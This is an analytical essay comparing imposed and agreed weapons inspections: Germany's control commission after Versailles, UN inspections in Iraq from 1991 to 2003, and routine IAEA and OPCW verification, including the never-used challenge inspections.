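A government's written protests can differ a good deal from its conduct once inspectors arrive. Germany has the earliest long record of conduct under imposed inspections. In 1919 the victorious Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles without German negotiators. The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men, dissolved its General Staff, and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Allied control commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study of post-war disarmament that Tanner (1992) edited for the UN, notes that governments at the time generally regarded intrusive inspection as incompatible with sovereignty. The German delegation offered to accept disarmament if Germany could join the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor,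 if the League's other members also reduced their arms, and if no foreigners supervised the process. The Allies declined to negotiate.

### Germany under the control commission

The inspectors achieved a lot in terms of quantity. Between September 1919 and the beginning of 1927, about 400 Allied officers and another 1,000 staff carried out 33,381 checks, all paid for by Germany. By the spring of 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. German authorities destroyed the weapons themselves while the commission watched.

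Much of Germany's disarmament came after the treaty's deadline of 31 March 1920. The German government slowed the work on purpose, hoping that the Allies would soften the terms. The army had also disposed of many weapons before the inspectors arrived, so nobody could establish how many there had been. Inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels in one Saxon plant. In the autumn of 1924, crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned Allied officers' vehicles. Because officials volunteered so little information, the commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what they exposed, using money that the German government had advanced for allowances.

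In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and Germany met most of the disarmament terms by that autumn. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, over unpaid reparations rather than weapons. Germany responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years. The threat produced more disarmament than the occupation did, presumably because in 1921 Germany could avoid occupation by complying.

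When inspections resumed, the Allies made more than 2,000 visits in five months and judged that Germany had complied with the terms in 95 per cent of cases. They considered the remaining 5 per cent serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland. They proved right to worry, because the violations included the survival of the General Staff. General Hans von Seeckt had been planning rearmament since 1920, and the army was developing tanks, aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union without telling Germany's civilian government the full extent of the work. The share of terms a state has fulfilled is therefore a poor measure of the military importance of those it has broken.

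The Allies withdrew the commission for diplomatic reasons. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League in September 1926, and the commission's mandate ended on 1 February 1927. A British member, Brigadier J. H. Morgan, said the Allies had given up the commission to secure Locarno. Days before they agreed to withdraw it, the *Manchester Guardian* published details of Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union, but the Allies did not act on the report. They had disagreed about the purpose of inspection from the start. France wanted to contain Germany indefinitely, while Britain wanted to readmit it as an equal. From 1923 the commission could act only unanimously, so British officers could block French proposals.

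Coe and Vaynman (2019) rate the commission more highly in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They cite British and French records in which officials who disagreed about most things accepted that intrusive supervision could verify German compliance. But the French officials accepted this in 1921 and 1922, when the work in the Soviet Union was barely beginning, and the commission could not have inspected that work because it was confined to German territory.

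Tanner blames the regime's failure more on the Allies' own failure to disarm than on their having imposed it. The treaty's military chapter began by presenting German disarmament as a step towards limits for all nations, but those limits never came. Iraq would make a similar complaint about unequal treatment in 1991. The unequal treatment of Germany may explain why its later governments found rearmament easy to justify and why many in Britain lost the will to object. It cannot explain the first violations, because Seeckt began his planning before anyone knew whether the other powers would disarm.

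### Finland's long adjustment

Finland had fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany, and its 1947 peace treaty limited it to an army of 34,400 and 60 combat aircraft and banned bombers, submarines and guided missiles. The Allied commission that had supervised the armistice left that year, so Finland was under imposed limits without continuing inspection.

Finland bent the limits but did not openly defy them. According to Tanner's summary of the Finnish chapter in his volume, Finland bought aircraft and missiles that the clauses prohibited by getting the clauses reinterpreted. In the early 1960s, for example, Britain and the Soviet Union accepted that the ban did not cover defensive missiles. Finland freed itself from the last military restrictions only in 1990, as the Cold War ended. The imposed terms therefore lasted more than four decades, but Finland bordered a superpower that had written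 them and had room for adjustment that Germany never had.

Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria signed similar treaties in 1947 and soon violated them blatantly. The Soviet Union wanted these violations because it was preparing for a possible war with Yugoslavia. Whether small states kept to these limits depended heavily on what the nearest victor wanted and hardly at all on who had consented to them.

### What Iraq hid and revealed, 1991–1995

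American forces captured many Iraqi government records in 2003, including tapes Saddam Hussein had made of his own meetings. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly uses these records to reconstruct how Saddam's government decided what to reveal.

Saddam at first wanted to continue his weapons programmes after the Gulf War. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme for enriching uranium, recalled an order to resume it immediately. The threat of renewed war soon changed Saddam's mind, and he had officials destroy the prohibited weapons and hide the evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, told the physicist preparing the nuclear declaration to include only activities that outsiders already knew about. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that any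 admission would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be short, so they also destroyed many of the records, which left them unable to prove for the next twelve years what they had got rid of.

American officials called Iraq's pattern of concealing its work and yielding when confronted "cheat and retreat". To cover up its work at Rashdiya, Obeidi's team stripped the centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica that would carry no traces of enriched uranium. In September 1991 Iraqi guards tried to stop inspectors from leaving a car park with documents on nuclear weapons work. When inspectors confronted officials with evidence about the Al-Atheer site, the chief inspector, David Kay, demanded better answers or the demolition of eight buildings, and Saddam chose demolition.

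On a tape from August 1991, Saddam complains that he has given up all his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and has received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. He seems to have counted the weapons he had destroyed in secret as concessions, but Washington could hardly reward him for destroying them while Iraq was hiding that he had done so.

Iraq objected for two years that Resolution 715, which provided for long-term UN monitoring, breached its sovereignty, but accepted it in November 1993. A CIA review after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had hoped acceptance would end sanctions immediately. When it did not, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, intending to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief. The Security Council stayed united, and he withdrew the troops.

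By mid-1995 inspectors had so much evidence of a biological weapons programme that Iraq admitted to having one, but it still denied filling any weapons. In August Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Within a week the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate had listed every secret Kamil knew, sorted by whether Iraq had declared it. Officials drove boxes of documents, microfiches and computer disks to Kamil's chicken farm, locked them in a henhouse and hinted to the inspectors to look there. Iraq now admitted that it had made biological bombs and missile warheads, and that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear weapon.

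The CIA's later review judged that the handover was a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden while saving face, and that major concealment ended that year. Western governments and their analysts assumed at the time that Iraq was hiding more, because its admissions showed how much it had successfully hidden.

### The collapse of access and the return of inspectors

UNSCOM responded to the 1995 revelations by investigating Iraq's system of concealment, which led inspectors to the forces that guarded Saddam. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, attempts to inspect the Special Republican Guard caused standoffs in March and June 1996. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, then reached an agreement with Aziz under which Iraq promised access to all facilities and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns, but Iraq continued to obstruct inspections.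 In February 1998 Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for visiting presidential palaces, which also broke down within months. Iraq had helped to write both agreements, though it accepted them under pressure, and this partial consent did not make the imposed inspections work.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors. In November, under threat of attack, it agreed to cooperate again, but then reversed itself. The UN ordered the inspectors out that December, and Saddam then refused to let them back. Writers often say mistakenly that he expelled them.

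UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, as American troops gathered in the region. Its inspectors usually got prompt access, including to a presidential palace. Hans Blix later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. Iraq also began destroying its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres. In its long declaration of December 2002, Iraq truthfully denied having prohibited weapons but offered little new proof. At a dinner in Baghdad in February 2003, an Iraqi official responsible for dealing with inspectors told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did.

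After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country without obstruction from the former government. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its findings, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American troops did recover thousands of old chemical munitions over the following years, left over from the arsenal of the 1980s. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group when it reported, was a former deputy head of UNSCOM. Before the war he had argued in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that any new inspectors would fail as UNSCOM had. His team's findings suggest that the earlier inspections had achieved most of their purpose, though no one had been able to show it.

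### Scoring the record

| Measure | Germany, 1919–27 | Iraq, 1991–98 | Iraq, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access given | Wide on paper; frequent obstruction and a halt of almost two years | Wide, but with standoffs that grew worse near security services | Prompt at nearly all sites |
| Completeness of declarations | Poor, with no reliable starting inventory | Poor until August 1995, much better afterwards | True on the main point, with little proof |
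| Duration of cooperation | Over seven years, until the Allies left | Seven years, until Iraq stopped | Under four months, until the invasion |
| Conduct when cooperation became costly | Secret work continued, partly abroad | Obstruction at security sites, then an end to cooperation | Destruction of missiles while expecting war |

Both imposed regimes gave inspectors more access than their reputation suggests, and more than most treaties require. Declarations were poor, as one would expect from Hurd's account of coercion. German and Iraqi officials mostly disclosed what others had already found.

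How long the inspections lasted is harder to interpret. Iraq admitted foreign inspectors for seven years under severe economic sanctions, which is a long time for inspections that supposedly rested only on force. Yet inspections in both Germany and Iraq lasted about as long as the enforcing powers stayed united, and neither government kept complying voluntarily after that, unlike Finland, which did so for a while with no inspectors present.

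Germany hid continuing weapons work, whereas Iraq after 1995 was mainly failing to prove that it had no banned weapons left. Iraq's conduct needs more explanation because the government was not protecting an arsenal.

### The cheater's dilemma

After the invasion many analysts concluded that Saddam had encouraged doubt about his weapons to frighten Iran, Israel or his own people. Pauly reports finding no new evidence for this in the captured records. The officials on the tapes worry much more about how Washington will react to their admissions.

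*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq had trapped itself, because new revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial also prevented it. A state that lied in its first declaration cannot correct the lie without proving that it lied. Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the IAEA's work in Iraq, gives an example, reproduced in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*. Iraq had never declared a filament-winding machine, and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. Admitting to it would only have made them ask what else was missing. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led much of the nuclear work, remembered that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

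Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam's own officials made the problem worse. He faced what social scientists call a principal–agent problem, in which a leader cannot easily get subordinates to carry out instructions faithfully. Even when Saddam authorised disclosure, people below him feared that revealing something new would anger him. An inspector could not tell whether a reluctant factory manager was following orders or ignoring them. This argument helps correct the assumption that a state acts with a single mind, but it does not by itself explain why Baghdad's policy changed so sharply in 1995 and again in 1998.

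### The assurance dilemma

Pauly looks for the missing explanation in the behaviour of the governments making the threats. Coercion works only if the target believes it will be punished if it defies the demand but not if it complies. Pauly's assurance dilemma is that the steps a government takes to make its threat more credible undermine its promise to withhold punishment if the target complies. He gives several reasons why targets fear being punished whatever they do. The same sanctions may serve several demands, so meeting one does not get them lifted. Several governments may be able to punish the target, and one of them can spoil a bargain with the others. A confession may also reveal new offences and invite new threats.

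All three applied to Iraq. The United States and Britain would consider lifting the oil embargo only after complete disarmament. France and Russia wanted to reward partial steps, but Washington could veto any such reward. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and called for a successor to Saddam's government. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Ekéus later said that his strategy required a credible prospect of lifting sanctions, which American politics ruled out.

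The tapes show Iraqi leaders losing hope of sanctions relief in roughly this order. In early 1995 Saddam objected when inspectors reopened questions about missiles that he thought were settled. "When we close this file, then start looking for its key", he said, the file was never closed. By the winter of 1995–96 his vice presidents were saying that relief had become a political matter that further technical cooperation could not affect. Saddam said the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. At a meeting in 1998 he claimed that Iraq had done 95 per cent of what the resolutions required and asked how many more years the last 5 per cent would take. He also told those present, who were not an obvious audience for propaganda, that Iraq had "not even one screw" left.

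Pauly rates the threats and assurances in each period and compares them with what Iraq did.

| Period | Credibility of threats | Credibility of assurances | Did Iraq make concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | High | High | Yes |
| 1991–93 | High | Medium | Yes |
| 1994 | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | Medium | Yes |
| 1996–98 | High | Low | No |
| 2002 | Higher | Low | Yes, readmitted inspectors |
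| 2003 | Higher | Lower | No |

Threats stayed credible throughout, so they cannot explain the changes in Iraq's cooperation up to 1998. Assurances, by contrast, strengthened and weakened along with that cooperation. Pauly concedes that 2002 does not fit this pattern, because Iraq readmitted inspectors when it had very little reason to expect relief.

The evidence for 1995 is weaker than the table implies. Pauly expected fuller disclosure once Kamil's defection meant that confessions would tell Washington nothing new. Iraq did disclose more, but so would a government that admitted only what it could no longer hide. The decline in cooperation from 1996 to 1998 is better evidence, because fear of discovery would not explain why a state with almost nothing left to hide preferred bombing to inspection. But American demands grew as the assurance weakened, which could also explain the decline.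 Pauly accepts that by 1998 the United States may have been demanding the Iraqi government's own removal, which no government would agree to.

### Inspection as a threat to Saddam's security

Saddam also had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him personally. Iraq's Special Security Organization both hid weapons programmes and protected him, so inspectors who learned how it moved documents might also learn how it moved Saddam. His palaces, where he slept, were large enough to conceal laboratories. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons and security policy, argues from the captured records that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s chiefly to protect the regime's security apparatus. According to Coe and Vaynman, who rely on his research, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites linked to the regime's security.

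Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as an instance of a general problem, the transparency–security trade-off. Access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that make the inspected state easier to attack. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that offers it a reward for not doing so. Cheating does not pay, and a deal can hold, if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k$$

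The right-hand side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. W is the value of a conflict to the state once it has the new weapons, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value a deal saves compared with a collapse, and therefore the most the other state can offer as a reward. A cheater loses this reward if the effort succeeds, because in the model everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the effort fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ.

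Better monitoring raises τ, so the inequality sets a minimum level of openness. If inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, there is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping its promise. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspectors learn nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

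Only very intrusive inspection could reassure Washington, because Iraq still had its weapons scientists and a history of fooling foreign intelligence. But Iraq would accept only limited access, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, whose guards the inspectors wanted to question. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no level of access would have satisfied both sides.

Their explanation, fear for Saddam's safety, accounts for where inspectors met resistance, while Pauly's, loss of hope, accounts for when that resistance hardened. Neither fully explains why Iraq let UNMOVIC visit a palace in the winter of 2002–03, when American hostility was at its height. The imminent invasion probably made the risk from inspectors seem small by comparison.

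Coe and Vaynman also assume that complete transparency would have prevented the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group satisfied Washington at modest cost, but the group worked in an occupied country, after the fall of the government whose cooperation had been in question. Stieb (2023), *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who emphasise fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who emphasise a wish to extend American dominance. If the latter are right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

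### The use of UNSCOM for intelligence

Iraqi officials worried about spies from the beginning. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described their fear that foreign intelligence services would tap into the systems inspectors set up in Iraq. The CIA did penetrate inspection teams and, according to accounts that Coe and Vaynman cite, used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. By then, Iraq had known for at least a year, from intercepted calls and faxes, that UNSCOM was also working with Israeli intelligence.

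UNSCOM depended on national governments for much of its expertise and for information about where to look. It could not have uncovered a hidden biological programme without their help, but a listening device that picked up Iraqi officials discussing concealment would also pick up talk about Saddam's movements. The United States used this access in its effort to overthrow the government, which went well beyond the disarmament mandate the Council had given UNSCOM. This also gave Iraq a truthful answer to the charge that only a state with weapons to hide would obstruct inspectors.

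States that invite inspectors also have reason to worry, because any inspector who sees secret sites may pass on what he sees. But imposing the inspections made the problem worse in Iraq, because the government could not set conditions on who came or withdraw from the regime without risking an attack.

### How much legitimacy explains

Saddam's government had argued since April 1991 that the whole regime the Security Council had imposed violated the UN Charter. Even if it believed this, its conduct gives little reason to think the belief determined what it let inspectors see. The Council's terms changed little between 1991 and 1998, but Iraqi cooperation rose and fell several times. Any lack of legitimacy was there throughout, so it cannot explain those changes on its own. The clearest example is that Iraq dropped its sovereignty objection to Resolution 715 once its leaders hoped for sanctions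 relief.

Iraq also raised objections of principle mostly at the sites the regime feared having inspected. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, recorded that Iraq justified restrictions at "sensitive sites" by citing national security, dignity and sovereignty. He thought Iraq was hiding documents there (Ritter 1998, *Saddam's Trap*). Dignity and sovereignty would apply equally to ordinary factories, where Iraq seldom stopped inspectors. In the private conversations that Pauly quotes, Saddam and his advisers discuss sanctions, American motives and what Kamil might reveal, but do not dwell on consent or Israel's exemption. However, Pauly selected these passages to test a theory about assurance, so the omission is only suggestive.

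Legitimacy may have mattered in a narrower way. Saddam's complaint about reopened files concerns fair procedure as well as self-interest. It resembles what Franck called a lack of determinacy, since nobody could tell Iraq exactly what would end its obligations. But a government that cared only about sanctions relief would have made the same complaint, so the Iraqi record is not enough to distinguish concern about fairness from self-interest. A clear rule for ending sanctions would have helped in either case. Resentment could explain why Iraq never volunteered much even in its more cooperative periods, but so could fear of the consequences.

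The effect on other governments is easier to see. Sanctions needed their participation, and the CIA later judged that by the summer of 1995 international will to sustain both sanctions and inspections was dwindling. China, France and Russia pressed for relief because ordinary Iraqis were suffering. After the bombing of December 1998 and the revelations about spying, UNSCOM could not return. The Security Council took a year to agree on a successor, and the Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China still abstained. The new commission recruited its inspectors as UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed most of its staff from governments. The change was a concession to Council members that no longer trusted the old arrangement at least as much as it was a concession to Iraq.

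The Washington Institute holds that inspections collapsed because the outside world failed to oppose Iraqi obstruction firmly, but this doesn't explain why support fell away. France and Russia had commercial reasons to want sanctions lifted, including oil contracts and old Iraqi debts, so their objections only partly show what they believed. But self-interest had not stopped them from voting for Resolution 687 in 1991, and the misuse of the inspectors gave them a respectable reason to stop enforcing it. Britain similarly changed its mind about Germany in the 1920s. In both cases the inspected government had resented the inspections from the start, and it escaped them when some of the enforcing powers no longer thought them worth defending.

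## The ordinary record of the IAEA and the OPCW

People who favour agreed inspections expect them to last longer than the imposed inspections of Germany and Iraq, because a government with its own reasons to admit inspectors will keep admitting them when nobody is threatening it. They also expect such a government to tell inspectors more. Most of the evidence comes from the many thousands of routine inspections carried out by the IAEA and the OPCW.

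### How agreement might make cooperation last

Few people have argued this claim step by step. The Non-Aligned Movement relied on something like it when it asked that the IAEA alone judge safeguards disputes, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its members, calls safeguards "a cooperative effort between the Agency and a State". Antonia Handler Chayes (2006) comes closer to an argument in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*. She writes that satellites could count large, fixed missile systems well enough during the Cold War, but they cannot tell whether a laboratory is making vaccines or germ weapons, and the instruments that might do so can fail from as little as 20 kilometres away. Inspectors therefore have to get close, and they need help from people who know the site. Chayes says it had been impossible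 to get enough of this help from the states that worried her most, North Korea and Pakistan, but she does not show that only consent produces it.

One way consent might produce cooperation is through authorship, since a government that helped write the rules should find it harder to dismiss them as foreign. In 1970 and 1971 a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model agreement that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still sign, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came out of more than a decade of talks in Geneva. States are also consulted after they join. When the IAEA recently revised its method for planning inspections, experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped estimate how long a secret nuclear plant would take to build. The agency's staff explained the new method to 25 members of the Board of Governors, and staff still agree the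 practical arrangements for visits in advance with each state's nuclear authority. By contrast, Iraq's ambassador commented on a finished draft minutes before the Security Council voted. But many states joined both treaties long after others had written them, so authorship can explain only some members' attitudes.

Equal duties should remove the grievance that Iraq and Weimar Germany both expressed. The IAEA's Statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members". Members can be equal in this sense and still receive different numbers of visits. IAEA staff list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel or building a hidden enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. They count two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. Short routes, and those that involve separated plutonium or highly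 enriched uranium, get more inspection. A country with an enrichment plant is therefore inspected far more often than a country with one research reactor, but any other country with the same plant would be inspected just as often. Franck accepted unequal treatment when a general principle supported it, and the IAEA can state the principle behind this difference.

Membership also gives states access to trade. Most suppliers of nuclear technology sell only to states that have put all their nuclear material under safeguards, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the more dangerous chemicals with non-members. Inspection can also help a state show that it is complying, a benefit that Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, describes in *On-Site Inspections*, a review by the Arms Control Association, an American research group. These benefits make the claim about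 duration more plausible but weaken any inference about legitimacy. A government that admits inspectors to keep its nuclear imports is acting from self-interest, and Hurd would expect it to stop admitting them once the imports no longer mattered.

Routine contact might build trust, or at least habits. The same national office receives inspectors year after year, and permanent committees take up disputes, so inspectors don't have to settle every quarrel on the spot. Chayes gives a reason not to expect too much from such contact. She had access to the classified minutes of the commission where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance with their arms treaties, and for the Reagan years she found little cooperation and much finger-pointing. She still thought the commission's greatest value was the continuing dialogue, stilted as it was.

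In Iraq, American intelligence used UNSCOM against the government that UNSCOM was inspecting. The IAEA and the OPCW limit this danger with rules that protect the host state's secrets. According to the Arms Control Association, they guard their raw inspection data carefully and employ inspectors who answer to the organisation instead of their own governments. A host state may also reject individual inspectors, which Iraq could not do after 1991. Even so, Chayes observes that the United States, Russia and China all cite trade secrets or national security when they resist intrusive inspection, and that these claims do not always hold up under careful analysis.

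### Members, visits and conclusions

Almost every state now has a safeguards agreement. Most have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a treaty that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. For a state with both in force, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Without an Additional Protocol, it can normally vouch only for the material the state declared. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which relieves them of many of the usual procedures.

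| Group of states | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement in force | 191 | June 2025 |
| Additional Protocol also in force | 144 | June 2025 |
| Small quantities protocol, revised text | 86 | June 2025 |
| Small quantities protocol, original text | 13 | June 2025 |
| Broader conclusion drawn | 75 | For 2025 |
| Evaluation for the broader conclusion still under way | 63 | For 2025 |

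The first four figures are the IAEA's own, and the last two come from the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responded to the agency's annual safeguards report. Membership is very wide, but the IAEA can fully vouch for only about 39 per cent of the states with agreements. Among those that have accepted both kinds of treaty in full, the share is 54 per cent. The number of states the agency can fully vouch for did not grow between 2024 and 2025.

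A state can fall outside the 75 without having done anything wrong, because the evaluation takes years and events can interrupt it. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, whose cooperation the European Union praised, because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. The agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities, but a Board resolution of the IAEA (2026) also recalled that the Board had found Iran in non-compliance a year earlier.

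In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place. This is a lot of access for an organisation that cannot force entry. But these figures are a poor guide to the 99 states with small quantities protocols, which are more than half of all states with safeguards agreements. Thirteen of them still use the original text, which suspends both the state's duty to give an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify. The agency has stopped drawing any conclusion about those thirteen. They remain members in good standing, and nobody knows how they would respond if inspectors asked for something difficult.

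The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and some of them gave up more under it than states usually do under IAEA inspections, which have mostly checked that states do not acquire nuclear weapons. By 2023, Indian Chemical News reports, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, 72,304 tonnes of toxic agents. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, which had spent decades building these weapons.

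The convention gave members until April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed a single extension of up to five years, to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline. Russia's delay came largely from a shortage of money in the early years, and the United States' from disputes over how to destroy the weapons safely near people's homes. The Chayeses thought causes like these explained most breaches. In December 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the destruction continue under closer reporting instead of treating the delay as a violation.

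The OPCW's members could be patient with Russia and the United States because inspectors had counted both countries' declared stocks and could watch them shrink. Iraq, which the Security Council kept under sanctions for years, had instead destroyed its weapons in secret. It is also hard to imagine what the OPCW's members could have done to Russia or the United States if they had voted the other way.

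The OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants that could be used to make weapons. It completed its 3,000th such inspection in August 2015, when Diplomat Magazine (2015) published its statement that the latest plants had all complied. The OPCW normally plans 241 of these inspections a year, but it planned fewer during the pandemic and 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, so the total should now be well above 4,000. It chooses the plants from those that members declare, and a state with a secret factory would not declare it. In 2026 the OPCW (2026) was still visiting undeclared sites in Syria, whose former government joined in 2013 but did not disclose the full extent of its programme. Thousands of clean inspections are therefore good evidence that declared plants comply but much weaker evidence about anything else, as the IAEA had already learned in Iraq.

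### Iraq's secret programme under agreed safeguards

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being threatened and ratified it in 1969. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in 1972. For most of the next two decades, IAEA inspectors travelled to the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found it all there.

In the 1980s Iraq built a programme to enrich uranium for weapons and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. It built a larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and never declared it. Iraqi scientists also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor under safeguards and separated a few grams of plutonium from it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to use the highly enriched fuel that the IAEA had been counting in a crash effort to build a bomb. The bombing of January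 1991 stopped the work. The Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its agreement that July, after inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council had uncovered the enrichment programme.

Iraq had been a good member by the most easily observed measures of cooperation. It gave inspectors access to the places on the agency's list for nearly twenty years, much longer than it tolerated UNSCOM. But its declarations were incomplete, and the inspectors had no good way to notice. The model agreement let the IAEA request a special inspection elsewhere if it thought its information was inadequate, but the agency had never used this power to look for hidden plants and had no intelligence service to tell it where they might be. Iraq's relations with the IAEA before 1991 were smooth partly because the agency required little of it.

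Iraq's case counts against the claim that agreement produces fuller cooperation. Saddam's government hid its nuclear weapons programme both from the inspectors it had agreed to and from those the Security Council sent. The Council's inspectors found it within months, though they had help that the IAEA had lacked, including foreign intelligence, an Iraqi defector and the pressure of sanctions. Still, consent did not make the government more candid about a weapon it wanted. Chayes writes that the discovery damaged the IAEA's credibility, and the Arms Control Association calls the restriction of inspections to declared sites an "unfortunate loophole".

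The IAEA fixed much of this by consent. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. The agency's staff then sorted the improvements they wanted into two groups. The first were those that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, and the second were those that needed new authority from each state. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

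A state with a protocol in force must report its uranium mines, research into the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter those buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere. Enrichment leaves tiny traces that are hard to remove, so wiping a surface with a cloth may reveal work that ended years before. Under these rules inspectors could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha, but finding Tarmiya would have been harder because someone would first have had to suspect it.

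The protocol is the best evidence that an agreed regime can correct a serious weakness without the correction being imposed. The inspected states agreed to let inspectors see more, and 144 of them now do. But it took almost six years to get from the finding against Iraq to the model text, and the protocol binds only states that choose to accept it. In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force. A government planning to do what Iraq did would have good reason to stay outside the protocol, although most of the 47 surely have other reasons. Chayes, writing nine years after the Board approved the model, thought it an important start but not a complete solution to finding undeclared work, and noted that states continued to resist unannounced inspections.

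### The inspection that nobody has requested

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention thought challenge inspections had solved the problem of undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. The treaty does not allow the inspected state to refuse. The state may negotiate limits on what the team sees, such as covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

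The Arms Control Association noted in about 2004 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and no later request is publicly known.

The favorable explanation for the disuse of these inspections is deterrence. A state that knows inspectors could arrive at any site within days may decide not to cheat, and then nobody needs to send them. The disuse cannot confirm this, because undetected cheating could also leave the inspections unused.

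The tool has gone unused even though members have made serious accusations against each other. At the convention's first review conference, in 2003, the United States publicly accused Iran of having a chemical weapons programme but did not ask for an inspection. In 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia. It invited OPCW experts to England to identify the substance, which they did, but did not ask them to search a Russian laboratory.

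The risks to the accuser probably explain more. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to name a place, which may reveal how it obtained its information. Four and a half days is long enough to clean a small laboratory or move its contents. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, and it may demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Members also have gentler options, such as asking another member for clarification or requesting technical help, as Britain did. Each year without a request probably makes governments more reluctant to file the first one, because a remedy that the negotiators meant to be available now looks like an extraordinary act of hostility.

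OPCW members have so far been unwilling to use challenge inspections, the strongest power they gave one another. After almost thirty years, there is therefore no evidence of whether an accused state would admit challenge inspectors when cooperating was against its interests, which is the most important test. The IAEA's special inspections have been almost as rare. Romania invited one in 1992, when a new government wanted to expose what its communist predecessor had done, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Agreed regimes can apparently include very strong powers, but someone still has to be willing to offend a fellow member by using them.

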